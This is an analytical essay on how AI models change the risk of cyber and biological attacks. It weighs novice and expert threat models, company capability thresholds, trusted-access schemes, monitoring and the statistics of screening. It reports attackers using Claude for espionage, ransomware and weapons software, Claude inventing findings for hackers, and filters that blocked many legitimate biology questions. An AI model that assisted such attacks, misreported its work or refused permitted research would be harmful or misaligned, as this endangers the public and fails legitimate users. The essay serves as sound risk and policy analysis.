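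Most attacks that criminals could carry out never happen. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2013) explains that an attack must make a profit across all its targets, including those that yield nothing. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally unlock a bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost more than the unlocked accounts are worth. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, adds that attacks on ordinary internet users must either be cheap to repeat or include an efficient way of finding vulnerable users.

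Suppose an attack costs $1 per target, works on one person in 10,000 and earns $2,000 each time it works. Attacking a million people would cost $1 million and earn $200,000, so nobody does it. If a tool cut the cost to 10 cents per target, the same attack would make a profit of $100,000. Lower costs can therefore lead criminals to use attacks they have known about for years.

This explanation is less reassuring about people who want to destroy things, because they don't have to earn back the money they spend, though their budgets are limited too.

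### What attackers do with AI

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes the best-documented case involving skilled attackers. In September 2025 the company detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its Claude model against roughly 30 organisations, with a handful of successful intrusions. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work, but it overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. The group could work faster and at a larger scale, but it still had to check Claude's results.

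Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They include a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and break-ins linked to ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing companies' data. A team of Chinese undergraduates used Claude to produce exploits, programs that take advantage of flaws in software. The students had some training but were far from a professional state unit.

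Less skilled criminals have benefited from AI too. In August 2025 Anthropic described someone who sold ransomware for $400 to $1,200 a package but seemed unable to build its essential parts without Claude. Claude filled the role that a skilled developer has in the rental market. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, a group of governments, has reported a less technical use, in which North Koreans invent identities with tools such as ChatGPT when they apply for remote computing jobs.

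Anthropic's 2026 report doesn't establish CyberScoop's conclusion that AI had removed the skill advantage of state hackers over lone criminals. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones, and the state group's 30 targets show that professionals benefit from AI too. The company can describe only the misuse it catches, which probably leaves out the most careful users. The hackers in the report used models below Anthropic's most powerful class, so the cases don't show what attackers could do with the strongest ones.

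A broader study supports a weaker conclusion. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned and had enough detail about. According to GovTech Review's *Anthropic study reports on AI use in cyber attacks*, attackers were using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations, and the old ways of telling high-risk attackers from low-risk ones had become less useful. An investigator who sees a complicated attack can no longer be confident that a highly trained person planned it.

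### From extortion to mass killing

Skilled cybercriminals commit extortion, a serious crime, so skill does not guarantee benign intent. Their crimes are much weaker evidence that skilled people might want to kill thousands. An extortionist needs victims who are alive and able to pay, and has good reason to avoid the attention that a massacre would bring. In May 2021 an attack on Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to much of the eastern United States, led President Joe Biden to threaten action against ransomware networks. Three criminal forums then banned advertisements for ransomware, and REvil announced its restrictions. The effect was limited, since the former leader of another gang soon opened a new forum for the trade.

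A rental market for weapons of mass destruction would also be hard to sustain. A ransomware developer earns a share of every successful attack, while a mass killing produces no proceeds to share. The seller would face an enormous manhunt for a single payment that few loners could afford. A. Q. Khan was able to sell nuclear technology because his customers were governments.

Software is also easier to learn from than biology. A program runs or fails within seconds, whereas Aum Shinrikyo spent years on biological agents without finding out why they didn't work. As a result, many more people can reach a dangerous level of skill in hacking than in biology, and how much AI helps hackers may be a poor guide to how much it helps people in a laboratory.

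The lesson about restraint applies better to biology. Many of these hackers had ordinary jobs or could have found them, and they turned to crime where it paid and arrest seemed unlikely. If biological work became cheap and hard to trace, scientists who wanted money would face some of the same temptations. Michael Just, the extortionist in Carus's records, was such a scientist. Blackmail may be a greater risk from such people than attempted mass murder.

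But blackmailers can lose control of their attacks. In 2017 North Korean hackers released WannaCry, ransomware that spread between computers by itself. It earned them roughly $140,000 and forced Britain's National Health Service to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. The same could happen to a blackmailer who released a contagious disease.

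## Who gains most from AI help

Claude sped up the work of a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group and supplied most of the skill for someone who sold ransomware but seemed unable to write it. Which kind of user gains most matters more for biological weapons, because malicious people may be much more common at one skill level than another.

### Two threat models

A threat model spells out who might cause harm, with what skills and motives, and by what route. Writers on AI and biological weapons mostly use one of two. In the novice model, AI gives malicious but unskilled people an ability they lack. In the expert model, AI makes people who are already skilled and malicious more likely to succeed, or makes their attacks more harmful.

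AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a guest essay, is a clear example of the novice model. It argues that the risk has been low because only a few hundred virologists from top programmes had the skill, and they have not wanted to start a pandemic. It claims that if hundreds of millions of people could get the same skill from a chatbot, the probability of a deliberate release would grow by orders of magnitude. This holds only if some of the newcomers have the motive and the chatbot enables a beginner to do the work.

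The novice model, like Amodei's warning, requires only that skill be scarce, though it would be more alarming if ability and malice were negatively correlated. The expert model requires some skilled people to be malicious. If the correlation is strongly negative, there are hardly any such people for AI to help. There are more if the correlation is close to zero or positive, or if organisations such as Aum Shinrikyo and state weapons programmes can turn ordinary scientists to malicious ends.

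Righetti's estimates for GovAI show how the two models can be compared. Multiplying out his scenario with strong AI help gives the number of people a year who would be both able and willing to produce an engineered virus:

| Group | Without strong AI help | With it | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate in laboratory biology | 0.009 | 0.018 | 5% |
| Bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics | 0.006 | 0.132 | 73% |
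| Everyone else | 0.002 | 0.040 | 22% |

On these figures, most of the new danger comes from graduates with some technical education, rather than from complete beginners or virologists. Part of the increase comes from Righetti's assumption that AI would double the willingness of the two less skilled groups to try. Without that assumption, the graduates would still account for about 70 per cent of the new danger.

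The table counts attackers but doesn't include how much harm each would do. If AI also made a biologist's typical attack about ten times worse and left everyone else's unchanged, biologists would account for half the increase in expected harm. The choice between the models therefore depends partly on whether AI mainly helps people repeat what experts can already do or helps experts do something new.

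### Where AI companies set their thresholds

The large AI companies publish thresholds, levels of capability at which they promise stronger safeguards. For chemical and biological weapons they describe the people a model might help:

| Company and version | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | People with basic technical backgrounds, making known weapons | A well-resourced team, making new weapons |
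| OpenAI, April 2025 | Novices with a basic relevant background, making known weapons | Experts, making highly dangerous new weapons |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Actors with low to medium resources, causing severe harm | None |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of a basic technical background. People with such a background make up Righetti's middle group and are much more educated than the average mass shooter. The policy's higher threshold concerns weapons that could do at least as much damage as Covid-19. A model reaches this threshold if a team with millions of dollars and recent doctoral graduates from leading programmes could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred.

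Anthropic has added and removed references to states in its thresholds. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). In May 2026 it rewrote its threshold for new weapons. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, records the change from helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" to replacing world-leading specialists. Anthropic called this a clarification, but the new threshold looks harder to meet, because a model could save an ordinary expert months of work without replacing the best people in the field.

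The companies set these thresholds without stating how common malice is at each level of skill. In effect, they assume that somebody malicious exists at every level, which is prudent given how little the historical record can show. But the wording doesn't cover a virologist working alone, who has more than a basic background but no well-resourced team. The filters on a public model would still apply to that person.

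In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said it was acting as though its models had crossed the lower threshold but not the higher one, according to a news report on Webull. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that the company also disclosed that its biological weapons filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. A contractor with such access could be a novice or an expert, so even a well-chosen threshold gives no protection where a company fails to apply the safeguards.

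### Beginners in the laboratory

In early 2026, the non-profit Active Site published the trial of 153 novices that found no significant help from AI. Transformer reported that many participants named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Each group had about 76 people, so the 5 to 7 per cent who completed the core tasks were four or five people per group. If AI had doubled the chance of success from 6 to 12 per cent, a trial of this size would have found a statistically significant difference only about one time in four. The result is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers, but weak evidence that they gave no help.

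The small numbers in Active Site's trial may also explain why its results appear to conflict with Anthropic's. According to Amodei, Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025 suggested that models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas, and the trial could easily have missed a doubling. The two may also have measured different kinds of work, since other studies find that AI helps more at a computer than at a laboratory bench.

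The Virology Capabilities Test, published in April 2025, measures a kind of knowledge that many people had thought AI could not acquire. The non-profits SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety built it with 57 expert virologists. Its 322 multiple-choice questions, many with images, cover practical laboratory problems. Questions often have about ten possible answers, several of them correct, and the test-taker must find all the correct ones to get the mark.

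The experts answered only questions in their own specialities and averaged 22 per cent. Richard Moulange, a biosecurity researcher at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in January 2026 that the best model, OpenAI's o3, scored about 45 per cent and teams of experts about 40. OpenAI's models improved quickly. According to AI Frontiers, the earlier GPT-4o did better than 53 per cent of the experts, o1 better than 89 per cent and o3 better than 95 per cent.

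Jasper Götting of SecureBio suggested to the publication Transformer that people call such knowledge tacit because they cannot hold so many scattered facts in mind without years of experience. An AI model can hold them all. If he is right, the public has been protected partly by a limit of human memory that AI has already removed.

But the test does not measure manual skill, and it presents each problem in an expert's words. A beginner whose experiment has failed may not know which details to report. When Google and Anthropic asked experts to probe Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 for help with biological threats, the models generally sped up experts but confused novices. The models flattered users, left out detail and showed poor strategic judgement.

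### Why the middle may gain most

Moulange and his colleagues sorted possible attackers into novices, highly capable individuals such as Bruce Ivins, and three grades of organised group. He thinks the people and groups in the middle of this range gain most from AI help. In January 2026 he said that researchers had looked for gains among novices without really finding any, but were finding them among people with doctorates.

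Wiblin explained this with an S-shaped curve that plots the chance of success against expertise. Novices fail with or without help, leading specialists succeed without it, and people between them gain most. The curve shifts with the task. For creating an entirely new kind of organism, perhaps only a state programme would be close enough to success for AI to make a difference, whereas novices might gain most from help with a simple chemical attack.

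A standard formula for such a curve is 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where *x* is a person's skill minus the difficulty of the task. Suppose, as an invented example, that AI adds 2 to everyone's *x*:

| Person | *x* without AI | Chance of success without AI | With AI | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | −8 | 0.03% | 0.25% | 0.2 |
| Trained biologist | −1 | 27% | 73% | 46 |
| Leading specialist | 4 | 98.2% | 99.8% | 1.6 |

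AI help raises the biologist's chance of success by far more percentage points than the novice's, although the novice's chance rises more than sevenfold and the biologist's less than threefold. The total added danger also depends on how many people at each level are willing. Here, about 216 willing novices would produce as many additional successes as one willing biologist.

Whether AI adds more successful attacks by novices or by biologists depends on how ability correlates with motive. About one American adult in 1,100 has a doctorate in biology. If biologists are as likely as other adults to want to commit a mass killing, there are about 1,100 willing novices for every willing biologist, and AI adds five times as many successful attacks by novices as by biologists. If biologists are five times as likely to want to commit one, AI adds equal numbers of attacks by the two groups. If biologists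 are less likely than other adults to want to, novices account for an even larger share of the added attacks.

The answer also depends on how unlikely novices are to succeed to begin with. If their *x* were −10, it would take about 1,600 willing novices to match one willing biologist, and biologists would add more successes even if they were no more malicious than anyone else. Trials like Active Site's are valuable because they show where novices are on the curve, which studies of motives cannot show.

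### Skilled users and newer models

Moulange's evidence about trained people came from Anthropic's studies of biologists with doctorates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave them little help with weapons-related tasks. Claude Opus 4 gave meaningful help, and with Claude Opus 4.5 they came close to the limit Anthropic had set in advance as critical. All three models came out in 2025.

Part of this picture is out of date for later models. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, says the model had probably crossed the threshold for helping people with basic technical backgrounds and could save experts substantial time. Anthropic put the resulting catastrophic risk at "very low but not negligible". When it released Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that its protein design experts had sped up parts of drug design about tenfold. That is a large gain,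 but these were skilled people doing legitimate work for the company that sells the model.

The threshold covers graduates in technical subjects, so crossing it would not mean that a complete beginner could succeed. A new trial using mid-2025 models would also be weak evidence about AI help at the end of 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models describes one model released in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, has safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has a different level of safeguards. How much users gain therefore depends on which version they can access as well as on their own skill.

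Anthropic aimed its first biology filters mainly at novices, because tests showed that models such as Claude Opus 4 could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic said it could no longer rule this out for its current models. The report includes five case studies of scientists Anthropic had blocked, and Anthropic did not claim that any of them intended harm.

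One of these scientists spent weeks planning research on a dangerous virus, but the filters confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged the help mainly clerical. In another case, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it called adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

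Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the findings before publication, described them as examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Anthropic did not go that far. For the expert model to hold, skilled people must want AI help with dangerous work and also intend harm. The cases show that skilled people in state-supported laboratories want AI help with work that could be dangerous, but not that they wanted to hurt anyone.

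Intent was clearer among people who used Claude on conventional weapons. Anthropic described four such operations, and in each the users already had the expertise and access to the hardware. A cell in northern Yemen used Claude in place of human software engineers, giving several copies different roles. The cell therefore did without some of the helpers whose refusal Kevin Kelly counts on, although Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of its requests. It test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success.

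A Russian team that Anthropic judged to be freelancers used Claude to write software for armed drones. The team used eight of its nine accounts only for ordinary freelance work. These cases support the expert model for conventional weapons, where many skilled people already have harmful aims. Biological weapons may attract far fewer such people.

### Amodei's "best objection"

Amodei thinks the best objection to his warning is that malicious people might never use an AI model for a biological attack, even if it could help them carry one out. Most lone attackers are disturbed and unpredictable, and they may not have the patience for a project that takes several months, even with a model guiding them. Such an attack might also infect the attacker, would be hard to aim at particular people and would not suit the military-style fantasies of many violent men.

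He adds that methods of murder seem to follow fashions. Serial killers were common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common in the 1990s and 2000s. No change in technology explains the shift, and he thinks violent people were copying one another. This supports the objection, since a method can be available for decades before it becomes popular. It also means one widely reported biological attack could quickly change many people's preferences.

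Amodei calls the objection "very flimsy protection". He writes that loners' motives can change for any reason, and that terrorists with an ideology will spend years planning, as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 did. Future biology might allow attacks on people of a particular ancestry, which would add a motive. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible. But over a few years and millions of people, he sees a serious risk of a major attack, because even an extremely rare motive "only has to materialize once".

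That last step needs a correction, because someone with the motive must also succeed. Suppose that 10,000 people want mass death and that each has a one in 100,000 chance per year of seriously attempting a biological attack. Over five years, the expected number of attempts is 0.5, and the chance of at least one is 39 per cent. If AI help makes nearly every attempt work, the danger is enormous. If one attempt in 50 works, the chance of a successful attack over those five years is 1 per cent. That would still be serious for an event that might kill millions, but it would not make the event almost inevitable.

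The objection barely weakens the expert model, since someone who has finished a doctorate has already shown patience. This may be one reason the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed mostly worried more about sophisticated actors. The article notes that a disgruntled virologist with AI help is more likely to succeed than an untrained person who wants to cause harm. This comparison between two individuals does not show which group would carry out more attacks.

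Moulange thinks the field concentrated on novices partly because undergraduates are cheap and plentiful test subjects and because the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, built its thresholds around novices. His complaint about this focus is fair as a point about research priorities, but novices would deserve attention even if each gained very little, because there are so many of them. In a footnote, Amodei similarly expects that where destruction is much easier than defence, the danger will come from the most numerous threats, which are likely to be small actors.

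### Attackers who consulted a chatbot

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) separates evidence about whether a system could serve a harmful purpose at all, how well it does so, and whether people use it that way in practice. Laboratory trials and virology tests provide evidence of how well a system performs. Researchers must rely on investigations and company monitoring for evidence of actual use, and these miss people who hide what they are doing.

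Amodei wrote in January 2026 that attackers had already used AI models, though not for biological attacks. On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, an active US Army Special Forces soldier, shot himself and set off an explosion in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. Seven other people had minor injuries. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives while planning the attack. OpenAI said the model had given him information already available on the internet, along with warnings. Livelsberger also had years of military training, so he is a poor example of a novice whom AI made dangerous.

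The February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, which killed eight people, required no technical help. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 because of conversations about violence, but had not told the police. The case fits Anthropic's remark that openly malicious users are often unsophisticated. Company monitoring may be best at finding the people described in the novice model, but it helps only if someone acts on the findings.

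Chatbots are now so widely used that some attackers will have consulted one simply because they consult it about everything, so a conversation alone is not evidence of uplift. Demonstrating uplift would require showing that the attacker could not have found the same help elsewhere, or would have given up without it. Neither the Las Vegas nor the Tumbler Ridge case shows this.

Guy Edward Bartkus, who died when he bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in May 2025, had a motive closer to the one Amodei fears. He believed that people should not be born. Prosecutors said he had used an AI chat program to research explosives, and they charged Daniel Park with supplying him with materials. Someone with Bartkus's ideology might welcome a plague, and he had a chatbot and a willing helper, but he chose to car-bomb a clinic that was seeing no patients that day. The bomb injured four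 other people.

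## What checking users' credentials can achieve

The attackers in Las Vegas and Palm Springs used chatbots that were open to anyone. AI companies now check people and organisations before giving them the strongest help with hacking and biology, an arrangement called trusted access. What a model will do for someone can then depend on their job or employer, which seems to assume that skilled people mean well.

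The bet is smaller than it looks, because a check can establish four different things:

- who the user is
- whether the user has a legitimate use for the model
- whether anyone could hold the user to account for misusing it
- whether the user means well

Only the last of these depends on a negative correlation between skill and malice. A passport identifies its holder whether or not that correlation exists, and a company that tests banks' defences needs hacking tools even if its staff are no less malicious than average.

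Accountability can change people's behaviour without changing their character. The scientist with $2 million in future earnings, who put the chance of capture at 5 per cent, might put it at 50 per cent once a company had a copy of their passport. Their expected loss from a crime would then rise from $100,000 to $1 million. This would not apply to someone who expects to die in the attack.

Limiting access also reduces the number of malicious users, even if credentials are no evidence of character. Suppose a country has 250 million adults, of whom one in a million is malicious and 200,000 qualify for access. If malice is as common among those who qualify as among everyone else, opening the model to all adults would give access to 250 malicious people, while opening it only to those who qualify would give access to 0.2 on average. A lottery for 200,000 places would reduce the number equally,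 but most of the winners would have no use for the model. The drawback of choosing by credentials is that the people who qualify are also the most able to do harm.

### Access to hacking tools

Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, approved users get Claude models with looser cybersecurity safeguards, in three tiers:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
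| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Typical work | Incident response, malware analysis | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids |
| Limit on users | None by default | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

An individual shows a government photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and describes their security work. A security-testing firm that wants Red Team Access needs a credential such as an industry accreditation. A smaller firm without one can instead show a business registration at least a year old, recognised certificates for two testers and a recent example of its work. The US government helps review applications for Specialized Access.

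Most of this evidence concerns identity, purpose and competence. The closest thing to a check on character is the background check, which the applicant's organisation must confirm it runs. Anthropic therefore relies on the employer's judgement of each person.

OpenAI's scheme, Daybreak, has two tiers. Individuals can join only the lower one, Blue, which is for defensive work. According to OpenAI, they must be at least 18, have a paid account and sign in with a physical security key. The identity check includes a government ID, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. The upper tier, Red, is for organisations, which need separate approval to use the specialised model GPT-6 Cyber.

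Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model for Red members, answered 95 per cent of requests for advanced work such as building exploits. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5 per cent, and the version for Blue members 2 per cent. Users who only proved their identity therefore got almost no extra help with the most dangerous tasks. OpenAI gave that help only to organisations it had approved.

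Google's equivalent is also for organisations. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes background checks on applicants' security history and record of ethical operations. Members may give access only to their own security teams, must track how employees use it, and may not resell it. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* reports that more than 650 partners had joined.

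In April 2026 Anthropic was giving about 40 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, while OpenAI was opening its cyber tools to users who verified their identity, as Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported. The companies' approaches are now more alike, with both giving individuals modest access and selected organisations much stronger access.

### Access to biological tools

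Companies more consistently ask users to belong to an institution in biology. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is a form for organisations, whose research purpose must fit their mission. Customers may use the models only for the work described in their application. Under the terms, they confirm that they have channels for reporting misconduct, controls on insiders and a named person who watches for insider threats. They must report suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours and cover third-party claims that arise from it. These duties give an employer reasons to watch its staff, whether or not biologists are unusually well-meaning.

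OpenAI has a more specialised model for biologists, GPT-Rosalind. Eligible organisations worldwide have been able to apply for it since September, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Anthropic reserves Claude Mythos 5.2 for vetted security teams and life scientists. The public version, Claude Fable 5.2, has stricter safeguards.

Many biological AI tools are much narrower than these models. They predict the shape of a protein, for example, or design a new one, and their makers often publish them for anyone to download. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, propose a scheme for such tools on behalf of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation. They sort tools into four levels of risk and distinguish between downloading a model and using it through a hosted service, where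 the developer keeps the only copy:

| Risk | Example | Who could download it | Who could use it as a hosted service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | Predicts whether two proteins will interact | Anyone | Anyone |
| Low | General model of protein or genetic sequences, not tested in a laboratory | Identified, legitimate users | Anyone |
| Medium | Designs variants of a virus commonly used in gene therapy | The same, if they have a reason to use it | Identified, legitimate users |
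| High | Trained on dangerous pathogens and validated with new experiments | The same, if they have a specific project that requires it | The same, if they have a reason to use it |

The hosted service has looser rules because its operator can watch how people use the tool, refuse a request or withdraw access. To count as identified and legitimate, a user needs a working email address or phone number and a plausible affiliation. To show a reason to use the tool, they need more, such as a video call or a government ID, together with publications or an employer in a relevant field. To check a specific project, the developer would look at grant documents or contact somebody else at the institution, but none of these steps tests the applicant's motives.

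In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) also propose three tiers of checks on users, modelled on banks' rules for preventing money laundering. They think content restrictions suit biology poorly because nobody can yet reliably predict what a new sequence will do.

### What the FBI checks

American law has required checks on laboratory staff for much longer. After the anthrax letters, Congress passed the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002, which lets a laboratory allow someone to work with the listed pathogens and toxins, known as select agents, only if that person has a legitimate need and the FBI has checked them.

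The FBI checks for facts such as a serious criminal charge or conviction, unlawful drug use, a dishonourable discharge, commitment to a mental institution and involvement with a terrorist organisation. People with doctorates are not exempt, and staff must pass the check again at least every three years. Since 2012, laboratories working with the most dangerous agents, including anthrax, have also had to assess each person's suitability before granting access and for as long as the person has it.

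The FBI's low rejection rate doesn't show whether the check works, because people who know they would fail may never apply, and few people who reach a laboratory career have a disqualifying record. The check is also narrow. Ivins worked with anthrax for several years while subject to it, because the formal psychiatric commitment that would have barred him came only in the month he died.

The AI companies' schemes therefore use different evidence than the law does. Anthropic asks a testing firm to prove its competence, which the FBI doesn't consider when it checks a microbiologist. A private company can't search the FBI's files, so it relies on documents, public records and the employer's statements. Neither approach directly tests whether someone wants to hurt people.

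### Two malicious applicants in 200,000

Even a very good test of intentions would have trouble with a trait this rare. A test that caught 90 per cent of malicious people and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest ones would be far better than any known method. If a company used it on 200,000 applicants, two of whom were malicious, it would on average catch 1.8 of them and flag about 2,000 honest people. Only about one flagged person in 1,100 would be malicious, and there would be a 19 per cent chance that at least one malicious applicant got through.

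The company could give the flagged people a second test. If it were as accurate as the first and their errors were unrelated, about 20 honest people and 1.6 malicious ones would fail both. But the number of malicious people missed would rise from 0.2 to 0.4, and somebody who can fool one test may well fool another.

The invented base rate is probably too high. Righetti estimates that 0.3 in a million biologists with doctorates would try to make a dangerous virus in a given year. At that rate, 200,000 of them would include an average of 0.06 such people a year. A yearly test would catch one about every 19 years and wrongly flag about 2,000 people every year.

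The National Academies described the same problem in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of the lie-detector tests that American agencies use to screen staff. In its example, ten of 10,000 employees are spies. If examiners set the threshold to catch eight of the spies, 1,598 loyal employees fail too. If they set it to reduce false alarms, only 39 loyal employees fail, but eight spies pass. The example assumes a more accurate polygraph than the evidence supports. The committee concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate to rely on for screening employees.

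Checking credentials avoids this large number of suspects because it only confirms that people work where they say they do, without trying to detect malice. Nobody has to investigate 2,000 honest biologists, but a malicious biologist who tells the truth about their employer will pass.

### People who pass

Insiders are the clearest example of people whom credential checks can miss. Ryan Goldberg worked in incident response before he joined BlackCat, and Anthropic lists incident response among the uses for Defense Access. He would have had an honest reason to apply, as well as a genuine employer and passport.

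An initial check also can't detect an intention that someone forms later. If half of the people who eventually misuse their access turn malicious after approval, even a test that catches 90 per cent of malicious applicants would stop only 45 per cent of offenders. Repeat checks are better at detecting recorded events, such as an arrest, than private grievances. OpenAI requires its biology customers to report any change to the information in their application, but an organisation can report only what it knows.

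Someone who steals an approved account gets its owner's privileges without passing any check. OpenAI makes this harder by requiring a physical key, so a thief who has only the password can't sign in. Anthropic requires organisations to replace the digital keys that connect their software to Claude at least every seven days, so a stolen one soon stops working. These measures don't stop someone who passes the check under an invented identity, because that person controls the account. North Koreans already use invented identities to get remote computing jobs, and comparing a live selfie with a physical ID would stop only the less careful.

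A state may not need to fake credentials. Biopreparat's institutes had trained scientists, an official civilian purpose and government support. The strictest check that Carter and Butchello suggest includes contacting a colleague who knows the applicant's plans, but a colleague at Biopreparat would have confirmed the cover story. Institutional approval is good evidence that the institution supports the work, but that is reassuring only if the institution's aims are benign.

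### Honest people who are refused

The same rules exclude well-intentioned people who lack the right paperwork. Carter and Butchello report that measures of legitimacy tend to favour established, wealthy institutions over new or unconventional ones, particularly those in poorer countries. One expert they interviewed wanted a person to judge each application instead of an automatic check. That would be fairer, but small academic developers would struggle to pay for it.

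If 5 per cent of 200,000 honest researchers had no recognised institution, a rule requiring one would shut out 10,000 of them, five times as many as the hypothetical test wrongly flags. Having no institution is a reason for more caution, because no employer is watching the person or can answer for them, but it isn't evidence of malice.

People with an institution can also lack access while a company is still building its scheme for checking credentials. In August 2026 Anthropic was still blocking professional questions about biology and drug development on its Claude Fable models, and biologists had to use its weaker Opus models, according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*. It had only just enrolled the first life scientists in a programme it was setting up with the US government to give access to the stronger Mythos models.

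Anthropic deliberately chose a very broad filter for Claude Fable 5. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the model by weeks or months. When the company narrowed the filter, the number of blocked biology questions fell by about 85 per cent, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*. Most of the earlier blocks had therefore stopped questions that Anthropic was willing to answer.

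### Models that anyone can download

Trusted access works only while the developer controls the model. Once the developer publishes the full model, some version will probably always be available, as Carter and Butchello point out, and users can remove its built-in safeguards. The best open-weight models are some months behind the leading closed ones, so a company that restricts a new ability delays its spread by roughly that long, unless the developers of open models also restrict it.

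A delay of a few months can be valuable in cybersecurity, where defenders can use the time to find and repair flaws. OpenAI presents this as the purpose of its scheme in *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*. The same delay is less valuable in biology, because a new vaccine or a better ventilation system usually takes longer to deliver than a software patch.

A developer that intends to publish a model can leave hazardous material out of the training data. This probably does little to limit the model's hacking skill, because hacking draws on general programming ability, which users want the model to have.

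Removing data might achieve more in biology. Carter and Butchello call data a key bottleneck for biological tools, especially those for pathogens, and much of a tool's danger may come from new experiments that only a few laboratories have done. Keeping those results private would also limit what later models can learn. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) treats controls on biological data, the subject of a paper in *Science*, as a complement to controls on tools. Either safeguard fails if somebody obtains the missing data and trains a copy of the model on it.

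### Watching what users do

Monitoring gives a company evidence about an approved user's behaviour. Carter and Butchello suggest that simply counting a user's requests or looking at their pattern could reveal unusual activity. By default, Anthropic keeps data from its Mythos models for 30 days to check for misuse. OpenAI may limit its more permissive models where it can't see how people use them, such as on another company's platform, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*.

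False alarms are still a problem. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1 per cent of 200,000 users each week, reviewers would have to clear 2,000 honest people weekly. They would at least have a record to read, and they could refuse one request without expelling the user. But skilled users can do the revealing part of their work without the model. Even a full record may leave their purpose unclear, as it did with the scientists Anthropic blocked.

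### Refusing some tasks to everyone

A company can also refuse certain tasks to everybody, regardless of their intentions. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes 542 biology questions that SecureBio wrote to test how well models draw such lines. SecureBio's experts judged that models should refuse 249 of the questions for all users and answer another 149 only for verified researchers. The test also measures whether models refuse too much.

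In cybersecurity, Anthropic lifts some limits for approved users and applies others to everyone. Approved users still may not use Claude for extortion or the mass destruction of data, and their approval doesn't loosen the safeguards on biology. A universal limit burdens the few honest experts who need the forbidden answer, and they often already know most of it.

The weakness that Feldman and colleagues see in content restrictions matters most for new designs, whose danger may not be obvious from the request, and less for plain questions about known weapons. Checks on users are therefore most useful when a dangerous task is hardest to recognise.

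### A second person and a second company

Armed forces require two authorised people to be present when anyone handles a nuclear weapon, so that one person can't act alone. If one employee in 10,000 were malicious and managers paired staff at random, about one pair in 100 million would have two malicious members. This calculation doesn't hold if the two know and recruit each other. Asahara's followers in Aum Shinrikyo also watched one another, which kept them obedient to him.

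The equivalent for AI is to split control of a powerful account, so that one person uses it and another reviews the records. OpenAI gives separation of duties as an example of the insider controls it expects from biology customers.

Designs on a computer are harmless until somebody produces them, and many laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order. These companies commonly check that a customer is affiliated with an institution, even when the sequence ordered is harmless. If the sequence resembles a pathogen or toxin, they often also ask for documents and the signature of the institution's biosafety officer. That is more than Carter and Butchello would ask of users of the riskiest AI tools.

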